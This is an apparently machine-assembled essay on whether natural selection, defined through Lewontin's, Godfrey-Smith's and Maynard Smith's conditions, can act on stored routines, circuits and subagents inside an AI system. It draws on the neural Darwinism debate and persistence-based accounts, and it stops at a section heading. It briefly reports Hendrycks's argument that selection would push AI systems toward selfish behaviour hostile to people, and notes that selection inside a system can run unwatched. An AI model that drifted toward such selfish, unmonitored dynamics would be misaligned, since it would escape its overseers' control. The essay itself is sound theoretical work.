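# When natural selection can act on processes inside an AI system: Lewontin's conditions applied

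## What Lewontin's conditions say and which parts of an AI they could apply to

A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, the variants differ in survival or reproduction, and offspring inherit the differences. These three requirements are called Lewontin's conditions, after the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who gave the best-known statement of them in 1970. Biologists use such summaries to teach the theory, and philosophers use them to work out how far the theory applies beyond plants and animals, for instance to culture.

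People have more recently extended the theory of natural selection to AI, mostly by treating whole AI systems as the competing individuals. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), for example, treats modified models or agents as the equivalent of offspring. But a single AI system also contains parts that could compete. Its neural network holds many small groups of connected units that do different jobs. It may also keep a library of procedures that worked before, and it may start further instances of itself to share a task. Some of these parts spread or last while others vanish. Natural selection could explain this wherever the parts meet Lewontin's conditions. Whether they do depends on exactly what the conditions require, and Lewontin worded them in more than one way.

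### Three wordings of the conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation). The different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness). Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations ("fitness is heritable"). Lewontin wrote that the population will change while all three hold.

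In this version, parents pass on fitness itself, which is a little odd. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a later version, from a 1985 book, in which Lewontin made traits heritable instead of fitness. Offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. He also described differential fitness as leaving different numbers of offspring, so the wording no longer mentions survival separately.

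Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why the heredity condition should apply to traits rather than fitness. Suppose tall individuals have more children than short ones, and height runs in families, but in the next generation tall and short individuals have the same number of children on average. Average height rose because children inherited height, even though they did not inherit their parents' fitness.

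The 1985 version still has a gap, because it defines fitness by the number of offspring, regardless of how quickly they are produced. Suppose one kind of cell splits in two every day and another kind every second day. Each cell leaves exactly two offspring, so the two kinds have equal fitness by this definition. Yet natural selection favors the fast kind, since after four days one fast founder has 16 descendants and one slow founder has 4.

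Godfrey-Smith's answer was to stop asking one formula to do two jobs. His general summary covers all genuine cases, at the price of predicting little: evolution by natural selection is change in a population due to variation among its members, where the variation causes different *rates* of reproduction and offspring inherit it. His recipe predicts change, but only under simplifying assumptions. It concerns a single trait Z in a population whose generations do not overlap, and it has three clauses:

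- Z varies.
- Z covaries with the number of offspring that individuals leave, and this is partly because Z itself makes a difference to that number.
- The variation is heritable, and inheritance does not push offspring in one direction.

The clauses about cause and direction are new, and each rules out a kind of case for which the older wordings give the wrong answer.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will shape whole AI systems, and an appendix gives an altered version of the recipe as the precise form of Lewontin's conditions. It replaces Godfrey-Smith's number of offspring with the "quantity of information" that individuals leave, and his heritable variation with variation that "can be retained". These changes loosen the conditions. A note that sits untouched in an AI system's memory for a year arguably leaves information and retains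 its variation, though it has no offspring. Whether such a case should count is disputed. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) recovers Lewontin's conditions as a special case, for populations that reproduce, of a wider process based on differential persistence, which means only that some variants last longer than others.

### No genes and no organisms

None of these wordings mentions genes. Lewontin deliberately specified no mechanism of inheritance, only a correlation between parent and offspring, and he noted that a population would evolve whether the correlation came from chromosomes, from the rest of the cell or from culture. He also left open why fitness differs, and his argument does not depend on scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, they undergo selection. An AI system with unlimited storage could therefore still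 have selection among the things it stores.

Godfrey-Smith lists two more things the conditions leave out that matter for software. First, variation need not be random. If new variants tend towards improvement, or are designed to be improvements, selection may explain less of the result, but it can still occur. Second, he sees no theoretical importance, within biology, in the distinction between natural and artificial selection. So a case does not fall outside the theory just because a language model wrote a new variant on purpose and a scoring program then picked it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* calls passing on learned improvements Lamarckian, after the older idea that organisms inherit what their parents acquired, and calls selection among existing variants Darwinian. A system that edits a saved procedure and then keeps whichever version scores better does both in one round.

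The conditions don't mention organisms either. In Lewontin's words, "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve". He applied this to populations and species, but a large part of the 1970 paper covers levels within and below the organism. In one of his cases, Sol Spiegelman's group put RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it and the raw materials for new strands. Copying mistakes produced variants, one of which resisted a chemical that inhibits copying. With the chemical present, this variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so they differed in fitness only when the chemical was present.

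Lewontin applied the same reasoning to abnormal mitochondria that crowd out normal ones inside a fungus, to chromosomes that get into more than their share of sperm or eggs, to tumour cells, and to the immune system, where an infection makes the cells with a matching antibody multiply faster than the rest. He also discussed cases where he did not find selection among the parts. On the view of life's origin that he reports, the first complex molecules varied a great deal, but none acted as a template for another, so without heredity there could be no selection among them. Basal granules, the structures at the root of the hair-like cilia of some single-celled organisms, replicate and affect the shape of the cell. Lewontin knew of no evidence that one variant of granule replicates faster than another within a cell, and he concluded that any selection due to their variation acts on the whole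 organism. The granules seem to me the most useful precedent for software, because a part can be copied and matter greatly to the system around it without any selection among such parts.

The level at which selection acts also affects how fast evolution happens. Lewontin expected heritability to be highest in units that cannot reshuffle their contents, such as organelles and gametes, because they pass on their information unchanged. A sexual organism, by contrast, breaks up its combination of genes each time it reproduces. Units with shorter lives can also evolve faster.

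### Heritability and the arithmetic of one round

Heritability is the degree to which offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the average member of the population. Godfrey-Smith measures it as the slope of the line that best predicts an offspring's trait from its parent's. At a slope of 1, a parent one unit above average has offspring one unit above average. At a slope of 0, the parent's trait doesn't help predict the offspring's.

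The breeder's equation turns this into a prediction:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, which is the average trait value of the parents, weighted by how many offspring each leaves, minus the average of the whole group before selection. The whole symbol h² stands for heritability, so the value is not squared again. R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next.

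A stored routine is a procedure, prompt or piece of code that an AI system saves after success and retrieves later. Suppose four stored routines run 1, 2, 3 and 4 checks before returning an answer, an average of 2.5. The evaluator, which is whatever in the system scores parts and selects which to keep, copy or delete, scores the results of routines with more checks more highly. The four routines leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies respectively, and the originals are then deleted. The new average depends on whether each copy runs as many checks as its original.

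| Checks in the parent | Copies left | Checks per copy, exact copying | Checks per copy, half-faithful copying | Checks per copy, redrawn around the old average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | none | none |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| **New average** | | **3.25** | **2.875** | **2.5** |

The fractions are expected values. The selection differential is 0.75 in every column because the evaluator made the same choices each time. With exact copying, heritability is 1 and the average rises by 0.75. With half-faithful copying, each copy keeps half of its parent's distance from the old average, and the average rises by 0.375. If the system redraws each copy around the old average, heritability is 0 and the evaluator's choices have no effect on the next generation.

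A more general piece of bookkeeping is the Price equation, after George Price, who published it in 1970:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a member's trait value, and w is its relative fitness, the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number. Δz is the average trait value of its copies minus its own. Cov(w, z) represents selection and is positive when members with high values of z leave more copies than others. E is the average over all the parents, so E(w Δz) is the average change in the trait during copying, with more weight on parents that leave more copies. In the example, the covariance is 0.75, and E(w Δz) is 0 with exact copying, −0.375 with half-faithful copying and −0.75 with redrawn copies. Adding the two terms gives the same three results as before, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.

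The Price equation has an advantage in cases where the breeder's equation fails. Suppose the copying step shortens every routine, so that each copy runs 0.75 fewer checks than its parent. The slope from parent to copy is still 1, so the breeder's equation predicts that the average number of checks will rise by 0.75, but the average stays the same because the loss in copying exactly cancels the gain from selection. Godfrey-Smith's clause against directional bias excludes this case, and he credits the point to the philosopher Robert Brandon.

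Less obviously, a population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still not change. Godfrey-Smith describes six individuals, three with a trait value of 1 and three with a value of 2. Five of them leave one offspring each, identical to the parent. The sixth has the value 2 and leaves seven offspring, but three of those have the value 1. Individuals with the higher value leave more offspring on average, and offspring tend to resemble their parents, but the next generation has six 1s and six 2s, so the average stays at 1.5. It doesn't rise because the individual with the most offspring also copied its trait least reliably. Something similar could happen in a library of routines if the most popular ones were also the longest and the hardest to reproduce.

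So the traditional conditions are a good approximation rather than a guarantee, despite Lewontin's claim in 1985 that they were both necessary and sufficient. They also cover only one round of selection at a time. With exact copying, the variance among the four routines falls from 1.25 to about 0.69 in the first round. If the evaluator keeps selecting for more checks, copies of the four-check routine eventually fill the library. Further selection can't produce a routine with five checks without new variation.

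### Drift and one-off sorting

The Price equation is an identity that holds for any two sets of things with links between them, and a positive covariance alone is not enough to identify its cause. If the evaluator broke and made its four copies by picking routines at random, the average number of checks would still rise by 0.75 or more in about 14% of rounds. Biologists call this drift, meaning change that occurs because some variants leave more copies than others by chance. Drift is strongest in small populations, and a library of four routines is very small.

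This is the reason for Godfrey-Smith's causal clause. The clause also deals with traits that spread only because they are correlated with a trait that affects copying. If routines with more checks are also longer, average length will rise with the number of checks, but there is selection on length only if length itself affects copying. This is hard to test in a wild population, but in software one can often add a check to a routine, change nothing else, and see whether the evaluator copies it more.

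Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between selection and drift is a fact about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* discusses their example of two types of organism. One leaves six offspring in warm years and four in cold years, the other does the reverse, and warm and cold years are equally likely. Standard models that track the frequency of each type from year to year have to treat the effect of the weather as selection. In the Price framework, it may count as selection or drift, depending on whether the modeller includes the weather when calculating the expected number of offspring. The same problem arises in an AI system whose tasks change from week to week. If a routine spreads because this week's tasks happen to suit it, its spread could be described as either drift or selection. The causal test is still worth running, but its result holds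 only for a stated range of tasks.

In one-off sorting, by contrast, the cause of a change may be clear. If someone deletes the routine with one check and keeps the other three, the average number of checks rises from 2.5 to 3 because of the trait, but nothing has reproduced. Lewontin's 1970 wording seems to cover this case because it includes survival as well as reproduction, while his 1985 wording does not cover it. Godfrey-Smith calls it culling and treats it as a fragment of natural selection, too far from the standard cases to be called natural selection by itself, although he thinks a sharp border would be artificial. Sorting alone can't produce a routine better than the best one there at the start, and three more deletions would empty the library.

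### What the conditions leave open

Lewontin's conditions don't determine the direction of change. If the evaluator instead rewards quick answers, the routines with 1, 2, 3 and 4 checks might leave 2, 1, 1 and 0 copies. Variation, differential fitness and heritability are all still present, but with exact copying the average number of checks falls from 2.5 to 1.75.

Something that meets the conditions can spread even if it harms the larger whole. Lewontin's best example is the t gene in mice. A male with one copy passes it to about 85% of his effective sperm, instead of the usual half, so selection among sperm strongly favours it. But males with two copies are sterile, so selection among mice works against it.

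Arguments about AI sometimes treat the two steps as one. Hendrycks writes that the Lewontin conditions "establish that natural selection would be present" among AI systems and would distort them in ways hostile to people. The conditions could support the claim that selection would be present, but the claim about hostility depends on a separate premise, which his paper argues for at length, that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Similarly, if the parts of a single system meet the conditions, then selection among them is possible, but one would still have to look at what the evaluator rewards to see what selection would favour.

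### Three kinds of part

The parts of an AI system do not all belong to one population. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have complained that Lewontin's principles do not define a population. An assistant may contain both a saved script for booking flights and a group of units that recognises grammar, but it makes little sense to ask which leaves more copies. The comparison has to be among parts of the same kind, under the same evaluator. Three kinds look promising enough to test.

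**Circuits and weights.** A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. The connections between units have adjustable strengths called weights, and a circuit is a group of units and weights that together do one job. A method called gradient descent trains the network by changing the weights step by step to reduce error. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes this as variation and selection inside one system, in which training amplifies weight patterns that help and diminishes others. On that reading, weight patterns clearly vary, but it is harder to say what the offspring of a weight pattern would be.

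**Stored routines and memories.** An AI system can save procedures and notes to a file or database, then retrieve and use the entries that seem relevant to a new task. These entries differ in content and in how often the system retrieves them. Some systems also rewrite or merge entries, which gives an entry something like descendants that resemble it to the extent that the rewriting preserves its content.

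**Subagents** are model instances started by another instance, which gives each one an instruction and a piece of the task and collects what they return. Copying is easy because a program can start as many instances as the hardware allows. But instances of the same model with the same instruction start out alike, so any heritable variation has to come from differences in their instructions, memories or weights.

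That last difficulty has also been raised about whole AI systems. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that AI already has plenty of selection but lacks heritable variation, because many models are single, monolithic entities that cannot generate variation by themselves. A single model may still hold thousands of memory entries that differ from one another, so the objection does not automatically apply to a system's parts. Who or what does the selecting also differs between whole systems and their parts. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will, at least at first, decide which AI systems receive computing power and so which lineages grow. Inside a system, the training procedure, the program that retrieves memories, or the instance that started the subagents makes the corresponding choices, and it can do so many times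 a minute with no person watching.

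## The view that selection needs copying

Lewontin's 1970 wording seems to cover parts that merely outlast others, but many biologists think natural selection acts only on things that give rise to copies, and that the copies have to inherit whatever made the original successful. The neurophysiologist William Calvin wrote in *Islands in the Mind* (1991) that Darwinism "is all about the copying success of patterns".

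The argument for this view is that sorting alone never produces anything better than the best variant already present. But once a good variant exists in two copies, one can change while the other stays the same, so little is lost if the change fails. Copies of a good variant can also replace poor ones, until every member of the population is a starting point for further improvement.

### Maynard Smith's units of evolution

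The British biologist John Maynard Smith turned this view into a definition in his 1986 book *The Problems of Biology*. A unit of evolution, as Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, report his definition, has three properties:

- **Multiplication.** The unit produces copies that can themselves produce copies, so one becomes two, two become four and four become eight.
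- **Inheritance.** There are several possible kinds of unit, and each kind produces more of its own kind.
- **Variability.** Inheritance is not completely exact, so new kinds appear.

Natural selection can take place among units if some of their inherited properties affect how long they survive or how many offspring they leave.

Mules and sterile worker ants are alive but don't multiply, so they are not units of evolution. Fires multiply, but they aren't units of evolution either, because they don't inherit traits from one another. One burning tree can ignite two more, and the number of burning trees can grow exponentially, but how hot each tree burns depends on its wood and the wind, not on which tree ignited it. Fires therefore never accumulate adaptations, however far they spread.

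Some chemical systems can copy themselves but cannot evolve. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* compares several self-copying systems made in the laboratory. Four based on RNA or DNA, including the one from Spiegelman's group, could evolve because the copying enzyme sometimes inserted a wrong building block and later copies repeated the mistake. Systems made of peptides (short chains of amino acids) or vesicles (tiny membrane sacs) also replicated, but they had no heritable variation.

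The definition doesn't specify what a unit is made of. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* (2024) attributes a similar position to Richard Dawkins, David Hull and Daniel Dennett, who call anything that can make copies of itself a replicator. DNA is their standard example, but they see no reason why other things couldn't qualify. *Evolvable Neuronal Paths* (2011) lists strings of binary digits in a computer program as units of evolution alongside living organisms. Software can therefore meet the definition, as long as something in it really multiplies.

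### The dispute over selection in the brain

Neuroscientists have argued over whether selection happens among the parts of a single learning system. In 1978 Gerald Edelman proposed that the brain works by selection among groups of neurons. He expanded the idea in his 1987 book *Neural Darwinism*.

Edelman's review article *Neural Darwinism* (1993) describes two stages of selection. While the brain develops, cells divide, migrate, connect and die in ways that genes don't fully specify. This produces many varied neuronal groups, each with hundreds to thousands of tightly connected neurons. Experience then strengthens some synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and weakens others. Groups that responded usefully to a signal become more likely to respond to similar ones, while the anatomy stays mostly the same. Edelman wrote that natural selection works through differential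 reproduction, whereas selection by experience works through "differential amplification" of populations of synapses.

Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and had also moved into brain research, attacked the theory in print and in public. According to The Scientist's *University Briefs*, he told an audience in San Diego that the book's claims for itself were misleading, although it contained "a number of sensible remarks and good ideas".

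Fernando and colleagues quote Crick's main arguments. Crick found no worthwhile analogy between natural selection and the developing brain. He accepted that one could speak of selection among synapses, with a stronger connection corresponding to a more numerous cell type in the immune system, but he pointed out that this description would fit almost every theory of neural networks. He was more sceptical about selection among groups. In Edelman's simulation of the brain area that handles touch, distinct groups emerged from a confused mass of connections. Crick thought this change too extreme to count as selecting groups and suggested calling it "group formation" instead.

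Crick's conclusion surprised the evolutionary biologist Richard Michod, who had reached the opposite one. In his analogy, organisms differ in reproductive success because they differ in how well they suit their environment, and the rules of genetic transmission turn these differences into changes in genotype frequencies. Similarly, neuronal groups respond differently to a stimulus because their connections differ, and the rules of synaptic change turn these differences into changes in the probability of later responses. Edelman sided with Michod, writing in 1993 that critics such as Crick had misunderstood the nature of selection.

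In Michod's analogy, the probability of responding stands in for reproductive success, although neuronal groups do not reproduce. Fernando and colleagues trace the dispute to two meanings of the word "selection", which George Price had already distinguished. In everyday use, to select is to pick a subset from a set, such as a few apples from a crate. In Darwin's use, the next generation consists of offspring, which are new things rather than a subset of their parents. Price wanted a theory general enough to cover both, and he told a friend that his equation applied to choosing a radio station with a dial as much as to evolution.

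Edelman's groups fit this general theory. The trait is a group's pattern of connections, and its amount is the probability that the group becomes active. But the groups do not multiply, so they are not units of evolution by Maynard Smith's definition. Fernando and colleagues therefore conclude that "neural Darwinism" is the wrong name for the theory. If so, Michod and Crick were both right, because the groups undergo selection in Price's sense, as Michod said, but not natural selection, as Crick said.

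They reach the same verdict, "selectionist" but not Darwinian, on most of the rival theories:

- Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that the young brain grows too many connections and then prunes those it doesn't use. As he first described it, this happens only once, and nothing copies the connections that survive.
- Sebastian Seung proposed a "hedonistic" synapse, which becomes more likely to release its chemical signal if reward followed the last release. Each synapse then climbs towards higher reward by trial and error, without passing anything to other synapses.
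- Yonatan Loewenstein showed that a broad class of learning rules makes the probabilities of different choices follow the replicator equation, the standard formula for how types spread in an evolving population.

Loewenstein's result looks like strong evidence for evolution in the brain. The replicator equation says that a type's new share of the population is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness:

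new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

A process can obey the equation for replicators without containing any replicators. If two strains of bacteria each make up half of a population, and one leaves four times as many descendants as the other, their shares become 80% and 20%. If a doctor thinks two diagnoses are equally likely, and a test result is four times as probable under one as under the other, their probabilities also become 80% and 20% by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The arithmetic is identical, but the diagnoses have not reproduced.

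Fernando and colleagues judge only two of the theories they review to be Darwinian. One is Calvin's proposal that patterns of activity copy themselves across the surface of the brain, although Fernando and colleagues note that no working model of it existed. The other is Paul Adams's, which treats a strengthened synapse as one that has replicated. They accept the part of his account in which synapses sprout new synapses elsewhere, but they object to counting strengthening alone as replication, because in evolution the two copies normally separate.

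Some of Edelman's defenders accept that his theory lacks copying but deny that this matters. *Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder* (2020) replies to Crick that the brain needs no replicator, only a repertoire of possible behaviours from which it can choose one that fits the situation. But the same essay says Edelman's theory "is not itself an evolutionary theory", which is most of what the critics wanted to establish. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* (2016) objects that the original theory also had only one round of variation and selection, even if that round took years. It adds that neurons and synapses are now known to appear and disappear repeatedly. Repeated rounds would answer this objection, but they would not supply any copying.

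### Why fitting the Price equation is not enough

Fernando and colleagues argue that satisfying the Price equation does not settle the matter in favour of Edelman's theory, because the equation is "dynamically insufficient". Calculating how a trait's average changes in one round requires the covariance between the trait and fitness in that round. The equation does not give the covariance for the next round, which depends on how the trait is distributed across the whole population.

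Two small libraries of stored routines can illustrate the problem. In each, a routine leaves one exact copy of itself for each check it runs, and the system then deletes the originals.

| | Library A | Library B |
|---|---|---|
| Checks run by the three routines | 2, 2, 5 | 1, 4, 4 |
| Average at the start | 3 | 3 |
| Covariance of checks and relative fitness | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Library after one round | four with 2, five with 5 | one with 1, eight with 4 |
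| Average after one round | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Library after two rounds | eight with 2, twenty-five with 5 | one with 1, thirty-two with 4 |
| **Average after two rounds** | **4.27** | **3.91** |

Someone who knew only the average and the covariance could predict the first round correctly, but not that the libraries would then diverge. Library A still has plenty of variation after one round, while Library B has nearly run out, so predicting the second round requires following the routines themselves. Maynard Smith said that he did "not understand" the Price equation for a related reason. He preferred models of mechanisms to statistical summaries. His definition, based on multiplying, inheriting and varying, at least begins to describe a procedure that one could run.

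*Price's equation made clear* (2020) presents the equation's generality as a strength. Biologists had long treated selection among relatives and among groups as additions to ordinary natural selection, and the equation showed that both are part of it. The equation could show this because it assumes so little about mechanism.

The Price equation is insufficient, as the objection says, but that doesn't show that selection needs copying. The equation fell short even though every routine in both libraries reproduced faithfully, so the defect is in the equation and isn't evidence about whether a given process involves copying. The insufficiency does mean that a process can fit the equation and still be poor at finding new solutions. Experiments are needed to determine whether copying makes a process better at finding them.

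### What copying adds to a search

Fernando and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence, the first from chemistry. There are about 10^130 possible proteins that are 100 amino acids long, far too many to make and test. Random search is easier with RNA, because many different sequences can do the same job. Even so, by one estimate, an even chance of finding a particular simple function requires between a billion and ten billion random 100-unit RNA molecules, and later work raised this at least tenfold. In simulations that combine selection with imperfect copying, a population of 10,000 RNA molecules typically finds its target in about 100 generations. The targets were different, so the figures don't give an exact ratio, but selection with copying needed far fewer molecules.

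Their other evidence is their own experiment, in which a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle in a black-walled arena with wildly changing light. Each search method had to design the robot's neural network and choose which camera pixels to feed into it. Good designs had 200 to 300 adjustable values. A design's score, at most 1.0, came from 16 simulated trials, with extra weight on the worst ones. Random designs averaged about 0.02. All the methods used the same random changes to produce new designs, and each was limited to 8 million evaluations.

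| Search method | Better designs get more of the search | Good designs spread to other places | Average final score | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population of 100 on a grid, copying between neighbours | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Population of 100, almost all replaced each generation | yes | yes | 0.82 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Competing hill-climbers | yes | no | 0.38 | 0.28–0.51 |
| Single hill-climbers with random restarts (five versions) | no | no | 0.03–0.15 | 0.00–0.29 |

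A hill-climber changes one design at a time and keeps the change if the score improves. The competing hill-climbers matter most here, because they differed from the grid population mainly in that a better variant could replace only its own parent, never a neighbour. They were also stricter about accepting worse designs, but loosening this rule made no significant difference. Runs with competition but no copying did clearly better than runs with neither, and quickly reached middling scores. But none got past 0.51, while the grid population found a perfect design in all 85 runs.

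The result supports the copying view on some hard problems. Fernando and colleagues chose a task with noisy scores and few good designs, which were far apart. They acknowledge that simple hill-climbing can match or beat a population where good solutions are easy to reach, and that it beat a genetic algorithm on a test problem designed to show the strengths of such algorithms. They also say that nobody has fully explained why populations sometimes do better. Every method in the comparison changed designs at random, whereas the usual training of artificial networks calculates which way to change each weight.

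The experiment also does not show that adaptation requires copying. Fernando and colleagues point out that several known learning methods improve by trial and error without storing earlier versions. They therefore reject as too strong the computer scientist Terry Van Belle's argument that Edelman's process amounted to random search without replication, because a group that changed for the worse could not return to its earlier state.

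### Could a brain copy its own patterns?

If copying is so useful, brains might do it too. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* (2008) pursued the idea that the brain contains units of selection, and the 2012 paper explains how such a unit might copy its wiring. Suppose each neuron in one layer connects to a matching neuron in another layer. Random stimulation makes the neurons in the first layer fire in an order that reflects how they are wired together, and the matching neurons receive signals in the same order. Synapses in the second layer strengthen when one neuron fires shortly before the next, so the wiring there gradually comes to resemble the first layer's.

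Copying is difficult because different circuits can produce the same firing patterns, and the number of such circuits grows with circuit size. With extra neurons to correct errors, the early simulations could evolve networks of 20 to 30 neurons towards a chosen wiring pattern. Fernando and colleagues call their proposals "toy models" and say that nobody knows whether such units exist in real brains. Their closest evidence is a case where one neuron appears to copy another's pattern of inputs. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* (2015), which simulates selection among neural circuits, also concedes that no experiment has demonstrated the copying it assumes.

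Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, changed what gets copied. Their approach, called Darwinian neurodynamics, treats a pattern of activity as the replicator, and the network that produces it is only a place for the pattern to live. Their model is a population of small networks whose internal connections stay fixed, so that learning changes only the connections to the output. Each network produces a signal over time, which stands for a possible solution to a problem. In each round:

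1. The model scores the signals of neighbouring networks.
2. A network with a better signal becomes a teacher, and one with a worse signal becomes a learner.
3. The learner trains until its output approximately matches the teacher's, so the teacher's signal has reproduced and the learner's old signal has disappeared.
4. Imperfect training and added noise make the copy slightly different, and other networks can learn the altered version in turn.

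The population retained its good solutions and kept improving them on two kinds of difficult problem: finding the shortest route through a set of cities, and finding high-scoring strings of binary digits when the effect of each digit depends on others.

This work makes the inheritance condition more demanding. Czégel and colleagues found a sharp error threshold, a level of noise above which the population loses solutions faster than selection can preserve them. They also argue that the networks must be able to copy far more patterns than the population contains, or the search soon runs out of new patterns to try. So a system that copies its parts may still not evolve for long if the copies are too inaccurate or the possible variants too few. Their simulation shows that copying can arise from ordinary learning, without special machinery for duplication, but it is not evidence about living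 brains.

### Cells that evolve inside one body

The copying view allows for selection within an individual. According to *Consciousness* (2025), the biologists August Weismann and Wilhelm Roux had already applied selection to parts of the body and to hereditary units inside cells. The clearest case is the immune system, which is also the field in which Edelman became known.

Lymphocytes are white blood cells that recognise foreign substances, or antigens. *The immune system as a system of relations* explains that each one carries receptors of a single type. Before it meets any antigen, the cell makes the gene for this receptor by joining segments chosen at random from three pools. If an antigen fits the receptor under the right conditions, the cell starts to divide. The joining is irreversible, so the daughter cells inherit the same receptor gene and form a clone of cells with the same target.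 Some lymphocytes, the B cells, then become cells that secrete antibodies.

B cells therefore multiply and inherit traits, and their fitness depends on the antigens present. They also continue to vary, and according to *Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder*, hypermutation increases their mutation rate by a factor of hundreds of thousands. The mutations occur in the part of the gene that determines which shapes of antigen the antibody can attack. An animal can thus produce and spread new antibody genes within its lifetime, by the same kind of process that changes a species.

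Tumours also meet the conditions, and Lewontin listed them among his cases in 1970. A tumour cell divides, its daughters inherit its mutations, and some acquire new ones. If a mutation makes cells divide faster or survive a drug, those cells later make up more of the tumour. The body gains nothing from this, but Maynard Smith's definition requires only that the cells are units of evolution.

Edelman's comparison with the immune system breaks down because synapses don't divide as B cells do. A B cell selected by an antigen soon produces many B cells, each of which can mutate separately, while a synapse selected by experience only gets stronger.

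### Strengthening a part is not copying it

The same distinction applies to software. Suppose an AI system has a routine that works well. The system could make the routine run twice as often by doubling its priority or by saving a second copy with the same priority. Someone counting only how often the routine runs would find the two cases identical.

Giving a routine high priority and copying it have different effects when the system next edits the routine. If there is only one version, a bad edit damages it. With two copies, the system can edit one while the other keeps working, and if the edit helps, it can copy the improved version over the old one or over a worse routine elsewhere. The number of routines doesn't have to grow. In the robot experiment the population stayed at 100, and Fernando and colleagues count it as replication when one place takes on the information held in another.

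On this view, natural selection does not act on a part that a system strengthens or weakens but does not copy, however much the part's influence grows. Examples are a synapse, a memory entry with a rising score, and a single connection in an artificial network.

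## The view that persistence is enough

Copying helps selection because it keeps a good variant in existence while other things change. A variant that lasts without being copied also remains available for later changes to build on. Several philosophers and biologists have therefore argued that lasting longer can substitute for reproducing. Most of them started by considering living things that are hard to sort into parents and offspring.

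### From aspen groves to memory

A quaking aspen can reproduce by seed, but it also sends out underground runners, which sprout what look like new trees but are branches of the same organism, sharing its roots. One such grove, Pando, covers about 40 hectares and has lived for thousands of years. It has done well by growing and surviving, so counting its offspring would miss most of its success.

*Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, by the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard (2008), instead measures fitness by how long lineages last compared with one another. A lineage can be a single organism that goes on living. Bouchard later also dropped the requirement of a population. The trunks of a single grove vary, and some thrive while others die, so he described selection among the parts of an "ensemble".

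The biochemist W. Ford Doolittle extended the idea to clades, groups made up of an ancestral species and all its descendants. Clades don't reproduce, but they change, and some last longer than others. Doolittle (2016) argued that selection among clades can maintain some of their properties. He also applied the idea to Gaia, the Earth's life and environment viewed as a single self-regulating system. Richard Dawkins and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had objected that there is only one Gaia and that it has no daughter planets, but this doesn't matter if survival alone is enough for selection. Doolittle and his colleagues later argued that what persists can be a pattern of activity, as a song outlasts its singers. For example, the nitrogen cycle has run for about 2.7 billion years, although the species that carry out each step have changed a great deal.

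Pierrick Bourrat, a philosopher of biology, adapted the usual measures of fitness and heritability to things that don't reproduce. *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures* defines the fitness of such a thing as its persistence through time. It also requires that fitness be compared in the same environment and over the same period, so a mouse that leaves ten young in a generation isn't fitter than an elephant that leaves one. Bourrat replaced ordinary heritability with "temporal heritability". As Papale (2021) explains in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, this measure counts a trait as retained if the bearer's offspring have it, or if the bearer itself persists and still has it.

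Bourrat's *A Pricean formalization of Gaia* uses the Price equation to extend natural selection to evolution without reproduction, and the same arithmetic is easy to apply to an AI system. Suppose a system has four stored routines that run 1, 2, 3 and 4 checks respectively, and it deletes the first and keeps the rest unchanged. The average number of checks rises from 2.5 to 3. The equation's covariance term is 0.5 and its second term is 0, so the covariance term accounts for the whole increase. If the system then edited the surviving routines, the second term would measure the effect of those edits on the average.

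Bourrat accepts that populations whose members survive without reproducing rarely evolve anything complex, because their numbers fall until none are left. But he argues that reproduction may have begun as an adaptation in such a population. A chance change lets one individual produce others, and if these inherit the ability, the population can stop shrinking. On this account, selection came before reproduction and so cannot depend on it.

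Mathieu Charbonneau identified two effects that reproduction has on a population as a whole. It replaces lost members, and it preserves the changes that selection has made, an effect he called memory. He then imagined a researcher who synthesises bacteria that can't divide. The researcher adds a poison, counts the survivors of each type, and synthesises a new batch in the same proportions. After enough rounds the most resistant type dominates, although no bacterium is the parent of any other.

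François Papale turned these ideas into a revised set of conditions. In its minimal form, selection needs only memory and variation that affects fitness, which can explain why some existing types become more common. To explain where new adaptations come from, he adds "regeneration", meaning any process that maintains the population's size. His example is an animal together with its microbes. In a model by the biologist Joan Roughgarden, young hosts pick up microbes at random from a shared pool. Hosts with more helpful microbes contribute more to the pool, so helpful microbes spread, even though no earlier combination of host and microbes is the parent of a later one.

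Papale also found a weakness in the aspen case. Each new trunk grows from an older one and may inherit its distinctive traits, so a grove could be a population of reproducing trunks. The grove's evolution would then be an ordinary case of selection with copying, at the level of the trunks.

### Competition among synapses

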